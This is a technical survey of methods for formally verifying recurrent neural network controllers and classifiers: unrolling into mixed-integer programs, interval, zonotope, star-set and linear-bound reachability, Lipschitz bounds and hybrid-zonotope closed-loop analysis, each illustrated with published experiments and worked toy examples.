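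An engineer can ask for two kinds of guarantee. The first is that a condition C holds after exactly k steps, such as "after 5 steps the cart is at most 10 from the start of the track". The second is that a condition C_1 holds until another condition, C_2, comes true, and that this happens within k steps. A condition may join comparisons with "or" but not with "and", because the method has to write the condition's negation as a single system of linear constraints. The first kind of guarantee covers only one step, so showing that a cart avoids a wall throughout its first eight steps takes a separate query for each step.

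In the unrolled network, each layer receives numbers only from the layer before it. An observation that the controller needs at step eight must therefore pass through seven layers first. Akintunde and colleagues give two ways of doing this:

- Input on Start multiplies all the observations by the network's input weights in the first layer, then carries the results forward until the controller needs them.
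- Input on Demand carries the raw observations forward and multiplies each one by the input weights only when the controller needs it.

If an observation has 2 numbers and the memory has 16, each waiting observation takes up 16 places in a layer with Input on Start but only 2 with Input on Demand. Akintunde and colleagues prove that both constructions give the same output as the recurrent network on every input sequence of the chosen length.

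To check that C holds after k steps, their algorithm starts with the constraints for the starting region. For each step, it adds constraints for what the controller observes, an unrolled copy of the controller that receives all the observations so far, and the plant's response. Finally, it adds the negation of C and calls the solver. Any solution is a run that ends with C false. If there is no solution, C holds after k steps from every allowed start.

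For the second kind of guarantee, the algorithm keeps only the runs in which C_2 has not yet come true. If no such run is left at some step, the guarantee holds. If one of the remaining runs violates C_1, or if any remain when the horizon is reached, the guarantee fails.

The method is sound because every real run of the modelled system satisfies the constraints, so the solver cannot miss a failure. It is complete because every solution is also a real run of that system, which rules out spurious counterexamples, and because there are only finitely many on/off patterns to search. Both claims cover only runs up to the horizon, and both assume that the solver's arithmetic is exact. Commercial solvers round numbers and accept tiny violations of the constraints.

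### The pendulum experiment

Akintunde and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called RNSVerify, which passes the constraints to the commercial solver Gurobi. They tested it on a standard task, keeping a pendulum upright by applying small rotational forces. The controller had 16 hidden units. At each step it received the pendulum's angle and angular velocity, scored two possible forces, −1 and 1, and applied the one with the higher score. The plant was a feed-forward ReLU network that approximated the pendulum's motion.

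The pendulum started between 0 and π/64 (2.8 degrees) to the right of vertical, at rest or moving right. The property to verify was that after n steps it would be no more than a threshold ε to the left of vertical. This tests only for overcorrection, so a pendulum that fell to the right would pass. The researchers tried horizons from one to eight steps and four thresholds between π/70 and π/10, on a laptop processor with 4 GB of memory. For ε = π/10, the problem sizes and solving times were as follows.

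| Steps | Variables, Input on Start | Seconds | Variables, Input on Demand | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 736 | 0.05 | 620 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 2.6 | 1,590 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 5,788 | 74 | 3,008 | 14 |
| 7 | 8,171 | 54 | 3,915 | 32 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 693 | 4,970 | 0.69 |

At eight steps, Input on Demand was about a thousand times faster with fewer than half the variables. Problem size alone can't explain this gap, especially since the same construction took 32 seconds on the smaller seven-step problem. Solving times for mixed-integer programs are erratic, because a lucky early split can eliminate most of the search. Input on Demand was still faster at every threshold from four steps upward, and at eight steps it was at least 300 times faster at all four thresholds. Akintunde and colleagues' timings show Input on Start slightly ahead in five of the two-step and three-step runs, although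 they write that Input on Demand was faster in all cases.

With three steps and a threshold of π/70, the tool found a failure. The pendulum starts exactly upright and at rest, and the controller applies a force of −1 at every step. The pendulum ends at an angle of −0.046 radians, just past the threshold of 0.045, still moving left at an angular velocity of −0.472. A tilt of 2.6 degrees is harmless in itself, but it is more worrying that the controller keeps pushing the pendulum over and never pushes back. Akintunde and colleagues suggest retraining the controller and checking it again. An engineer should first replay the trace on the real pendulum or an accurate simulator, because the solver found it in an approximate model.

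### Sharing the memory between steps

The number of variables in this experiment grows faster than the number of steps because the algorithm unrolls the controller's whole history again at each step. To compute the eighth action, it adds a new network that starts with an empty memory and recomputes all eight hidden states, although the network for the seventh action already contains the first seven. With 16 hidden units, eight steps therefore need 16 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 576 hidden ReLUs, whereas reusing the earlier states would need only 16 × 8 = 128.

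The waiting observations make this worse. A network unrolled to length n has about n layers, each carrying up to n − 1 observations for later use, so it needs roughly n²/2 places to hold them. Summed over all the steps, the total is about n³/6. The published variable counts for both constructions fit a cubic formula exactly. If it continues to hold, 50 steps of the same pendulum would take about 1.5 million variables with Input on Start and 340,000 with Input on Demand.

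*Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) removes the repetition by giving the hidden state h_t at each step its own variables, once, and linking them to those of the previous step by the network's update rule. The action at step t and the memory at step t + 1 then both refer to the same h_t. Each observation enters the problem at the step where it occurs instead of later. The encoding is still exact, but each further step now adds a fixed number of variables. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) proves that if one step of the system takes m variables to describe, then t steps take at most (t + 1)·m.

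The 2025 paper also reduces the number of binary variables. Before calling the solver, the program computes a lower and an upper bound for the input of every ReLU, step by step. If the bounds show that a ReLU is always on or always off, the program replaces it with a linear formula. The paper illustrates this with a small network that has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, both between 0 and 1:

y_1 = max(0, x_2 − x_1)

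y_2 = max(0, x_1 + x_2)

z_t = max(0, y_1 − y_2 + z_{t-1}), with z_0 = 0

The task is to show that z is at most 2 after three steps. Bounds alone cannot show this, because y_1 can be as large as 1 and y_2 as small as 0, which allows z to rise by 1 at each step and reach 3. But the bounds show that x_1 + x_2 is never negative, so y_2 equals x_1 + x_2 and needs no binary variable. The exact constraints then prove that z is at most 2. If x_2 is at least x_1, then y_1 − y_2 equals −2x_1, and otherwise it equals −x_1 − x_2. Neither is ever positive, so z stays at 0 however many steps are taken. The bounds were too loose because they allowed y_1 and y_2 to vary independently.

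Hosseini and colleagues compared the three approaches on Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft must land between two flags in variable wind. Their controller had two recurrent layers of 32 units each, and the property was that the craft's tilt would be below a threshold after t steps. Each run was limited to 10,000 seconds on a 16-core workstation. For the strictest threshold, π/30, they measured the following times in seconds.

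| Steps | Whole history unrolled at each step | Shared hidden states | Shared hidden states with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1 | 5.8 | under 0.1 |
| 3 | 413.8 | 25.6 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 8,648.9 | 77.7 | 50.4 |
| 6 | over 10,000 | 92.9 | 73.1 |
| 8 | over 10,000 | 335.9 | 193.4 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392.0 | 396.2 |

Sharing the hidden states made the check about a hundred times faster at five steps and let it reach ten. The bounds settled the first three steps without the solver and made the ten-step check three to four times faster. But the time still rises much faster than the number of variables. With shared hidden states alone, it roughly doubled with each of the last three steps. If that continued, a 20-step check would take about 16 days.

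### How large a controller this can handle

The ten-step Lunar Lander check, with 64 hidden units, appears to be among the largest exact checks of a recurrent controller in a closed loop published in 2025 or 2026. Smaller networks allow longer horizons. Hosseini and colleagues also checked whether a pendulum always swings upright eventually, searching up to 20 steps ahead. With 10 hidden units, each run took about three minutes or less. With 20 units, runs took from 36 minutes to almost two hours. With two layers of 10, three of the four runs hit the time limit. Adding controllers also increases the computation. When two or four agents, each with a network of two layers of eight units, had to spread out over a set of landmarks, the time grew almost exponentially over horizons of up to nine steps.

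The record is hard to establish because researchers test on different plants, properties and computers. In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) found no standard benchmarks for properties that span several steps and called scalability the main bottleneck. Jacoby and colleagues note that speech applications may need hundreds of steps. On speaker-recognition networks, their invariant-based method, which makes no copies of the network, ran orders of magnitude faster than unrolling.

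The drone controller of Eschmann and colleagues acts 100 times a second, so ten steps last 0.1 seconds and 20 steps last 0.2. Its 16 hidden units fall within the range of these experiments, but its gated recurrent unit isn't piecewise linear, so it can't be encoded exactly as a mixed-integer linear program. An engineer would have to approximate its smooth curves and products with linear pieces, each of which makes the program larger.

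A short horizon matters least when the aim is to find mistakes. The pendulum controller's error appeared in only three steps, and a counterexample is valid even if the tool could not have searched further. A proof that a controller is safe for a tenth of a second is much less useful, unless something else guarantees that the danger has passed by then.

### Approximate plants and unknown memories

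The motion of most plants isn't piecewise linear. For example, gravity pulls on a tilted pendulum in proportion to the sine of its angle, and the constraints can't contain a sine. Replacing sin θ by θ is accurate near the vertical but too large by about 0.005 at π/10. Akintunde and colleagues point out that linear pieces can approximate such functions to any precision, but more pieces mean more binary variables, and some error always remains. In a closed loop, the error at one step also changes the state where the next step starts. A proof about the approximate pendulum therefore doesn't necessarily hold for the real one.

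The later encodings offer a way around this. Hosseini and colleagues allow a plant to have several possible next states, which they use to model the wind in Lunar Lander. An engineer who knows how large the approximation error can be can use the same method to allow every next state within that distance of the computed one. The constraints then over-approximate the real plant, so a proof also holds for the real plant, but a counterexample may be spurious.

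The horizon is harder to avoid. One idea is to cover the whole flight by checking a short window that could begin at any moment. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) does something similar for controllers that use cameras. It unrolls a few control periods at a time, which reduces the over-approximation error but makes each query harder. A recurrent controller complicates this approach because its memory isn't empty when a window begins mid-flight. The check therefore needs a set of starting hidden states that includes every one the controller could have at that moment.

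For the drone controller, letting each hidden number start anywhere between −1 and 1 would be sound, but the solver may report spurious counterexamples that begin from hidden states the controller can never reach. Marzari and colleagues identify ruling out such states as a central open problem for recurrent controllers. They write that most existing methods check small changes to the inputs over a fixed number of unrolled steps and do not account for uncertainty in the hidden state.

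## Tracking sets of hidden states step by step

Unrolling gives a solver every step of a run in one problem, which grows with the horizon. A program can instead start with a set containing every hidden state the network may begin in, compute a set containing every state it could be in one step later, and repeat. Each further step needs only one more pass through the same small network.

Every unstable ReLU can fold the true set, so most methods track an over-approximation of it. Each step starts from the previous step's over-approximation, so the errors can compound.

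### Intervals

The simplest shape is a box, which stores only a lowest and a highest value for each hidden number. The program finds the highest possible value of a weighted sum by using the highest value of every number with a positive weight and the lowest value of every number with a negative weight. It does the reverse to find the lowest possible value. A ReLU's output never falls when its input rises, so the program applies the ReLU to just the lowest and highest values.

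In the one-cell network of Jacoby and colleagues, the cell starts at 0 and each input lies between −3 and 3. The first sum lies between −3 and 3, and the cell between 0 and 3. The second sum lies between −3 and 6, and the cell between 0 and 6. After five steps the interval runs from 0 to 15, which proves, using only five additions and no solver, that the output cannot reach 16. The intervals are exact here because each step takes a new input and uses each number only once.

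Intervals stop being exact when the same quantity enters a calculation twice. Suppose the toy network has a second output, the content of the cell minus the latest input. After two steps the cell can hold up to 6 and the input can be as low as −3. The interval method ignores the cell's dependence on the input, so it allows an output of 9. But the cell only reaches 6 if the latest input was 3, which makes the output 3. Since s_2 − x_2 always equals the larger of s_1 and −x_2, the output never exceeds 3.

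### How the error builds up

A network with two hidden numbers, a and b, and no inputs shows what this forgetting does over several steps:

a_t = max(0, 0.707·(a_{t-1} − b_{t-1}) + 20)

b_t = max(0, 0.707·(a_{t-1} + b_{t-1}) − 8.28)

Each step rotates the point (a, b) by 45 degrees around (20, 20). Both a and b start between 19 and 21, so the starting set is a square. The values stay far above zero, so the ReLUs never switch off. After one step the square stands on its corner, after two it covers the same region as at the start, and after eight every point is back where it started.

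| Step | True range of each number | Range according to intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 to 21 | 19 to 21 |
| 1 | 18.6 to 21.4 | 18.6 to 21.4 |
| 2 | 19 to 21 | 18 to 22 |
| 4 | 19 to 21 | 16 to 24 |
| 8 | 19 to 21 | 4 to 36 |

The interval is correct after one step, since each number can reach 21.4. But when a is 21.4, b must be 20. The box does not keep this connection, so it includes four corners that the network can never reach. The next rotation turns the whole box, corners included, and the program draws a new box around the result. Every step multiplies the width by √2 (about 1.41), so eight steps multiply it by 16.

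If values above 30 were bad, the intervals would cause a false alarm at the seventh step. At the ninth step, they would extend below zero, so the program would start treating two ReLUs as unstable even though neither ever switches off.

Suppose each step also moves the point 10% closer to the center, so that the influence of past states fades. After eight steps the true square has shrunk to 43% of its original width, but the boxes have grown to almost seven times the original width. The boxes would stop growing only if each step moved the point more than 29% closer to the center. A controller can therefore be stable even though the interval bounds on its hidden state keep growing.

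The remedy is to record where each number came from. The starting values are a = 20 + e_1 and b = 20 + e_2, where e_1 and e_2 are unknown numbers between −1 and 1. After one step, a is 20 + 0.707·e_1 − 0.707·e_2 and b is 20 + 0.707·e_1 + 0.707·e_2. When the program subtracts b from a at the next step, e_1 cancels, and a becomes 20 − e_2. After eight steps, the formulas return to the original ones with no error. A zonotope is a set in this form, with a center plus multiples of shared unknowns that each range from −1 to 1.

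Zonotopes handle any linear step exactly, but an unstable ReLU is not linear. If its input z lies between −1 and 1, for example, a zonotope method can replace the output with 0.5·z + 0.25 + 0.25·e_3, where the new unknown e_3 covers the error. The set still grows too large, but now only because of the ReLUs.

### Linear bounds

A related approach puts one straight line above each non-linear function and one below it. For an unstable ReLU whose input z lies between l and u, the upper line is

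y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

and the lower line can be y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z. The program then works backward from the output to the inputs. Wherever it meets a hidden number, it substitutes that number's upper line if the number has a positive weight and its lower line if the weight is negative. At the end, only the inputs are left.

For the second output of the toy network, the lines are s_1 ≤ 0.5·(x_1 + 3) and s_2 ≤ ⅔·(s_1 + x_2 + 3). Substituting both gives

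s_2 − x_2 ≤ x_1/3 − x_2/3 + 3

The right-hand side is at most 5. This bound is tighter than the 9 from intervals because the two occurrences of x_2 partly cancel, but the true maximum is 3. Linear bounds are exact on the rotating network for as long as the program can verify that the ReLUs stay on.

In *POPQORN*, Ko, Lyu and colleagues (2019) applied this idea to recurrent networks. They knew of no earlier method that gave guaranteed robustness bounds for such networks. They wanted to find how much an input sequence can change without changing a classifier's answer. Their method computes a lower bound on the score of the correct class and an upper bound on the score of every other class. If the lower bound is above all the upper bounds, no allowed change to the input can alter the answer. A binary search then finds the largest change for which this holds.

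The experiments used networks that read images of handwritten digits in 4, 7 or 14 pieces, one per step. For comparison, an attack searched for small changes that alter the answer. The table gives the average change per input number for networks with 32 hidden units.

| Network | Steps | Proved harmless up to | Attack succeeded at | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain recurrent | 4 | 0.0190 | 0.256 | 13 |
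| Plain recurrent | 7 | 0.0131 | 0.242 | 19 |
| Plain recurrent | 14 | 0.0083 | 0.289 | 35 |
| LSTM | 4 | 0.0202 | 0.255 | 13 |
| LSTM | 7 | 0.0165 | 0.264 | 16 |
| LSTM | 14 | 0.0099 | 0.315 | 32 |

The real limit lies between the two figures, because a better attack might succeed with a smaller change. The attack needed changes of similar size at every length, while the proved figure fell by about half, which suggests that most of the growing gap is over-approximation. Network width had much less effect than length. With four steps, going from 32 to 128 units in the plain network raised the ratio only from 13 to 15.

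On a server with 16 graphics processors, 1,000 samples took about four hours for LSTMs with four steps and a day for those with 14. This is partly because the method needs a range for every hidden number before it can draw the lines, and finding each range means working back to the first step.

### Products in gated networks

The LSTM (long short-term memory) in these experiments is a gated network, like the drone controller's gated recurrent unit (GRU). It carries two vectors, a cell state c_t and a hidden state h_t, and updates them by

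c_t = f_t·c_{t-1} + i_t·g_t

h_t = o_t·tanh(c_t)

The gates f_t, i_t and o_t determine how much to keep, add and pass on, respectively. Each gate applies a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, to a weighted sum of the current input and the previous hidden state. The proposed new content g_t is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of another such sum.

A line cannot bound a product of two varying numbers tightly, because the product forms a curved surface over both of them. Ko and colleagues therefore place one plane above the surface and one below it. For σ(v)·z, where σ is the sigmoid, the upper plane has the form

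σ(v)·z ≤ α·v + β·z + γ

They searched for good values of α, β and γ by gradient descent, which adjusts the numbers in small steps that improve the result. They also derived bounds for GRUs, but their main experiments used only plain networks and LSTMs.

The choice of plane can matter more than one might expect. A GRU replaces each hidden number by a weighted average of the old value and a new candidate:

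h_t = k·old + (1 − k)·new

Suppose that k lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and that both values lie between −1 and 1. An average of two such numbers can't exceed 1. Intervals allow 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, because they let k and 1 − k both be 0.6. The following two planes are valid upper bounds on the products:

k·old ≤ 0.4·old + k − 0.4

(1 − k)·new ≤ 0.4·new + (1 − k) − 0.4

When the program adds them, k cancels and the total is at most 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1, which is exact. The planes 0.6·old − k + 0.6 and 0.6·new − (1 − k) + 0.6 are also valid upper bounds, but their sum can reach 1.4, which is worse than the bound from intervals.

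Prover, from *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020), adjusts its approximation to the property being proved. It first uses linear programming to find planes that fit each surface closely. This step doesn't consider the property, so a close fit may still give a poor final bound. Prover then splits the problem and uses gradient descent to adjust the planes for the property. In the paper's small example, an LSTM cell receives an input between −1.2 and 1.2, and the adjusted planes prove that one output always exceeds another. The result is sound even if the search doesn't find the best planes, because any plane that stays above or below the surface is a valid bound.

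*A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (2022) describes Cert-RNN, another successor to Ko and colleagues' method. Cert-RNN encloses the altered inputs in a zonotope and passes the zonotope through a plain recurrent network or an LSTM. *STR-Cert* (2024) uses Prover's bounds for the LSTM layers of systems that read text in images.

### Star sets

A star set is like a zonotope, except that its unknowns can also constrain one another. It contains all points of the form

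h = c + α_1·v_1 + … + α_m·v_m

where c is the center, the v_i are fixed vectors, and the α_i are unknowns that satisfy a list of linear inequalities. Any bounded region with flat sides and no dents can take this form, so a star can fit tightly where a zonotope, which is always symmetric around its center, cannot.

*Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability* (Tran, Choi and colleagues, 2023) uses star sets to follow ReLU networks from step to step. At each step, the program performs two exact operations. It multiplies the center and vectors of the current star by the network's weights, then adds the star of possible inputs by summing the centers and joining the two stars' lists of vectors and inequalities.

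An exact version of the method splits the star in two at every unstable ReLU. One part gets the condition that the ReLU's input is at least zero, the other that it is negative, and the program sets that ReLU's output to zero in the second part. On the toy network's second output, this gives the true maximum of 3. However, with n hidden units and p ReLUs in the output layer, there may be as many as 2^(Tn+p) stars after T steps.

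Tran and colleagues tested the method on small networks that recognize speakers, which Jacoby and colleagues had built for their invariant method. Each input is a list of 40 numbers that stay the same at every step. Tran and colleagues checked whether changing an input by at most 0.01 could alter the network's answer at the final step, using 25 inputs and between 2 and 20 steps.

On the smallest network, the exact method was on average about ten times faster at 20 steps than RNSVerify, the unrolling tool of Akintunde and colleagues, but times varied widely between inputs. Ten of the 25 inputs still needed only one star after 20 steps, and 20 of the checks took less than 1.2 seconds. For one input, the number of stars rose from 3 at five steps to 34, 377 and finally 4,181 at 20 steps, and the check took more than six minutes. These are all Fibonacci numbers, which corresponds to exponential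 growth of about 62% per step, far below the theoretical maximum.

The exact method also contradicted an earlier result. Jacoby and colleagues' tool had classified this network as robust for all 25 inputs at every length, but Tran and colleagues found counterexamples for 12 of them at 20 steps. When they raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1, the tool still classified every case as robust. Perhaps the two programs encoded the question differently, or one contains an error. Running the network on the counterexamples would settle the matter. A proof that an algorithm is sound does not rule out mistakes in the program that implements it.

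To avoid the multiplying stars, an approximate version keeps one star and encloses each unstable ReLU in a triangle. It introduces a new unknown y for the ReLU's output, with three conditions:

y ≥ 0

y ≥ z

y ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l)

The triangle is the smallest convex shape that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u. It still includes points that are not on the graph, and on the toy network's second output it gives a maximum of 5, no better than the linear bounds. Its advantage is that it keeps both lower conditions, while linear bounds can use only one.

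The values l and u come either from linear programs, which are slow but accurate, or from a quick estimate that ignores the inequalities between the unknowns. A user can also combine the two, using linear programs only for the ReLUs with the largest triangles. The table shows how many of the 25 cases Tran and colleagues proved with each method alone, and the average time per case, for two networks. Each network has eight memory units followed by five ordinary layers of 32 ReLUs.

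| Memory units | Steps | Proved, accurate ranges | Seconds | Proved, quick estimates | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers of 4 | 5 | 25 | 0.07 | 22 | 0.02 |
| Two layers of 4 | 10 | 25 | 4.2 | 14 | 0.05 |
| Two layers of 4 | 20 | 21 | 509 | 12 | 0.43 |
| One layer of 8 | 5 | 22 | 0.10 | 13 | 0.01 |
| One layer of 8 | 10 | 17 | 0.81 | 8 | 0.02 |
| One layer of 8 | 20 | 17 | 10.6 | 9 | 0.07 |

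Over all six networks and all lengths, the accurate ranges proved 2,463 of 2,850 cases (86%), and the quick estimates proved 69%. The unproved cases may be real weaknesses or false alarms. The times for the two-layer network show that the number of stars alone is not enough to judge a method. The method only ever uses one star, but each step adds unknowns and inequalities to it, and each linear program has to include all of them.

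In 2025, Choi and colleagues published a sparse version of star sets that addresses this growth. Many entries in a star's tables are zero, because an inequality from an early step cannot involve unknowns that entered later, and the sparse format does not store those zeros. Zhang and Xu credit sparse stars with making the approach more scalable. Software now also applies them to LSTMs and GRUs, which Tran and colleagues had left for future work. Researchers are also still working on refinement, in which a program tightens the approximation where a first attempt fails. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (2026) is one example.

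### From classifiers to controllers

Ko et al. and Tran et al. tested classifiers under small changes to their inputs. Much of their approach also works for controllers, because a drone's hidden state follows the same kind of update rule as a speaker recognizer's. Given a set of hidden states and a set of observations, any of these methods can compute a set that contains every action the controller might take. The reported success rates and running times are less likely to apply to controllers.

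The sets are usually much larger for a controller than for a robustness check. A robustness check allows each input to vary by 0.01 around one known value, but a safety check might cover every position within a metre and every speed the drone can reach. Wider ranges make more ReLUs unstable, and the planes around a gate's curved surface fit it less closely. Tran and colleagues found that, even within the small range they tested, larger changes increased the computing time, except with the quick estimates.

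A classifier also only has to be right at the end. In the speaker experiment, one input failed the exact check after 10 steps, passed after 15 and failed again after 20. For a controller, the failure at step 10 would count regardless of what happened later.

The methods also differ in where the observations come from. Tran and colleagues combine every possible hidden state with every possible input, which is correct if someone can alter each input independently. In a closed loop, the next observation and the controller's hidden state both depend on the controller's earlier actions. A method that treats them as independent is still sound if its set of observations is large enough, but it includes combinations that never occur and misses the corrections that keep the system stable. Zhang and Xu preserve this dependence with hybrid zonotopes, which add binary variables to a zonotope.

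In one experiment, Ko and colleagues let only one step of the input sequence change. Their network recognized digits from the movements of a pen, and in one example it tolerated larger changes to later points than to earlier ones. An engineer could use the same calculation on a controller to bound the effect of a single faulty sensor reading and find when it would do the most harm.

### Bounding the sensitivity

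The studies above start from a known memory. If a controller's memory is uncertain, because a check begins mid-flight or the controller has just restarted, it is useful to know how much a difference in memory can change the output. A Lipschitz constant answers this. It is a number L such that, for any two runs,

change in output ≤ L × change in inputs and starting memory

where both changes are ordinary straight-line distances. Such distances suit the rotating network well. A rotation never moves two points closer together or further apart, so L is 1 after any number of steps as long as the ReLUs stay on.

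Paul Hamelbeck and Johannes Schiffer compute an upper bound on L in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*. They unroll the network and compare two arbitrary runs. The slope of the hyperbolic tangent is always between 0 and 1. So if the inputs to a unit differ by Δv between the two runs, its outputs differ by an amount Δφ that has the same sign and is no larger. In one inequality,

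Δφ·(Δφ − Δv) ≤ 0

Each unit has one such inequality at every step. The method assigns each inequality a non-negative weight and searches for the weights that give the smallest provable L. This search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices, so solvers can find the best solution without splitting into cases. The result is only an upper bound because the inequalities use the limits on the curve's slope, not its exact shape.

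The researchers trained 100 networks to predict the water levels in a simulated system of three tanks, and computed the bound for sequences of 1 to 100 steps. To see how tight it was, they searched for pairs of runs with the largest possible effect, which gives a lower bound on L. For one step, the proved bound was less than 1% above the largest effect they found. The gap rose to about 30% for long sequences and then stayed there. Random sampling underestimated the sensitivity even with ten million pairs, and the shortfall grew with the length of the sequence.

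These figures look much better than the factor of 35 in Ko and colleagues' experiment, but the tasks differ and the networks were unusually favorable. Hamelbeck and Schiffer trained them until the table of weights that acts on the old memory could no longer increase the distance between any two memories. The influence of the starting memory faded, so the sensitivity levelled off after about ten steps. In a network that amplifies small differences, L can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer. The method applies to plain recurrent networks, but the products in a GRU have no slope limits of this simple kind. Restricting the inputs to their normal range, from −1 to 1, tightened the bound by only 1.1% on average.

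An engineer can use L to apply the result of one simulation to nearby runs. If L is 2 and the simulated output stays at least 0.1 away from the bad values, every run less than 0.05 away from the simulated one is also safe. This requires L to hold at every step, so the program must solve the optimization once for each length and take the largest result.

However, the distance of 0.05 covers the whole sequence. In the tank system, 100 steps contain 300 input numbers. If all of them are off by the same amount, that amount can be at most 0.05/√300, or about 0.003. The bound also gives an error from 90 steps ago the same weight as a recent one, even though the older error has almost no effect on the network by then. Sensitivity bounds are therefore best suited to small errors around a run that the engineer already knows.

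## Checking the controller together with the system it steers

The plant's state and the controller's hidden state both depend on the controller's earlier actions, so a check of the closed loop has to track the two states together.

A simple example is a cart whose controller can remember one number, h. The cart starts between 0 and 2 metres to the right of a marker. At the first step the controller stores this distance as h and leaves the cart where it is. At the second step it moves the cart left by h, so the cart always ends on the marker. If a verification program tracks the position p and the memory h as separate ranges, each from 0 to 2, it calculates that the final position, p − h, could be anywhere from −2 to 2. It would then report a possible collision with a wall 1 metre to the left of the marker. If the program instead writes both numbers with the same unknown, p = 1 + e and h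 = 1 + e, where e is between −1 and 1, then p − h is 0 and the false alarm disappears.

### Pairs with a common start

Zhang and Xu apply this idea to a whole closed loop of ReLU networks. They compute state-pair sets, which contain every pair (x_1, x_t) for which a loop starting in plant state x_1 is in state x_t at step t.

1. It describes the possible starting states by a formula with shared unknowns and sets all hidden states to zero.
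2. Each layer combines its own old hidden state with a new input from the layer before. Since the formulas for both use the same unknowns, the program can stack them into one formula for pairs. This excludes combinations that would require two different starting states.
3. The program multiplies the pairs by the layer's weights and applies the ReLUs.
4. The output of the last layer is the plant's next state. The program joins its formula to the one for x_1, which gives the state-pair set for that step, and then moves on to the next step.

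The program computes both forward and backward reachable sets from these pairs. For the forward set, it keeps the pairs whose first state lies in the starting region and collects their second states. For the backward set, it keeps the pairs whose second state lies in the target and collects their first states. In the cart example, every pair has the form (p, 0). No pair ends at the wall, so the backward set of the wall is empty.

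Forward sets usually take less computation. The program can begin with the allowed starting states, while a backward check needs pairs for every state the plant might start in, and this wider range makes more ReLUs unstable. Backward sets are most useful after a failed check because they contain every starting state that leads to the failure, while a solver's counterexample gives only one.

### The cost of an unstable ReLU

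Zhang and Xu represent these sets as hybrid zonotopes, which have the continuous unknowns of an ordinary zonotope and also binary unknowns that can only be −1 or 1. Linear equations can link the unknowns.

A ReLU with an input z between −3 and 3, as in the first step of the toy network, shows how this works. Let b be a binary unknown and e_1 to e_4 continuous ones. The input and the output y are

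y = 1.5 + 1.5·e_1

z = y − (1.5 + 1.5·e_2)

and the unknowns must satisfy

e_1 + e_3 = b − 1

e_2 + e_4 = −b − 1

If b is 1, the last equation forces e_2 to be −1, so z equals y and both can take any value from 0 to 3. If b is −1, the equation above it forces e_1 to be −1, so y is 0 and z lies between −3 and 0. Together, these cases give exactly the graph of the ReLU. One more equation sets z equal to the weighted sum that the ReLU receives.

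Each unstable ReLU therefore adds four continuous unknowns, one binary unknown and three equations to the state-pair set. N of them add 4N, N and 3N respectively, the totals that Zhang and Xu give.

Finding out which ReLUs are unstable requires a range for each one's input. Exact ranges would require solving two mixed-integer linear programs per ReLU, so Zhang and Xu use CROWN, a fast method based on linear bounds. Loose ranges only add unneeded binary unknowns for some stable ReLUs, and the final set is just as exact.

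A set with N binary unknowns can have up to 2^N pieces, so the user can cap the number of binary unknowns at N_b. The program ranks the unstable ReLUs by −l·u/2, the area of the triangle that would replace the graph of a ReLU with an input between l and u. An input between −3 and 3 scores 4.5, while one between −0.1 and 3 scores 0.15. The N_b ReLUs with the highest scores, across all layers and steps, keep their binary unknowns. For the rest, b may take any value between −1 and 1, which turns the graph into the triangle. Raising the cap never makes the set larger, and once N_b reaches N the set is exact.

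With nine unstable ReLUs and a cap of two, the program adds 43 continuous and 2 binary unknowns instead of 36 continuous and 9 binary. The number of equations stays at 27, but the set now has at most 4 pieces, down from 512.

### Two carts for 0.4 seconds

Zhang and Xu's main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers. The plant's state is the carts' two positions and two velocities. They trained a recurrent network with 4 hidden units to imitate the carts and another with 8 to imitate an existing controller that keeps the carts near their resting positions. The number of unstable ReLUs was 3, 5, 6 and 9 at steps 2, 3, 4 and 5.

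They computed the exact forward sets and looser ones with a cap of two. As expected, the looser sets contained the exact ones. They also computed the backward set of a small unsafe region and followed it forward to obtain all the unsafe sequences. In a second example, with 10 hidden units, the set at step 5 shrank as they raised the cap. The cart states are 0.1 seconds apart, so the main example covers 0.4 seconds of motion. The paper gives no running times, so the method is hard to compare with the ten-step checks of Hosseini and colleagues.

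In Zhang and Xu's method, the formula for step 5 contains unknowns for every unstable ReLU since the start, which is why N kept growing. They describe the method as working without unrolling, and the program does avoid building one long feed-forward network or carrying observations from layer to layer, but the unknowns still accumulate, as they do in the encoding by Hosseini and colleagues. Checking whether a hybrid zonotope touches the bad states requires solving a mixed-integer linear program at each step after the first. If N continued to rise by two per step, there would be about 100 binary unknowns at step 50. The cap can limit that number, but the continuous unknowns would keep increasing and the program would over-approximate most of the ReLUs.

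The main advantage is that one set of state pairs can be used to answer questions about many starting regions and targets. The exact backward sets are probably new, but Akintunde and colleagues had already verified a recurrent controller together with its plant in 2019.

As with the approximate pendulum of Akintunde and colleagues, the guarantee covers only an approximation, in which the controller network is connected to a second network that stands in for the carts. Zhang and Xu trained the second network on randomly generated sequences, and their calculation does not allow for any difference between its predictions and the carts' real motion.

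### A competition without recurrent controllers

If the controller has no memory, the plant's state is the state of the whole loop. Researchers have made much more progress on this case. The main comparison of tools is ARCH-COMP, an annual "friendly competition" with a category for neural network controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its eighth edition, which had four tools and 12 benchmarks.

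None of the benchmarks has a recurrent controller. The organisers define the controller as a feed-forward network that receives the plant's current state. VerticalCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance system that advises a pilot to climb or descend, comes closest to having a memory. It chooses among nine networks according to the advice it gave one second earlier. That memory has only nine possible values, so a program can handle each one separately. Even so, CORA, one of the tools, needed a special algorithm for it.

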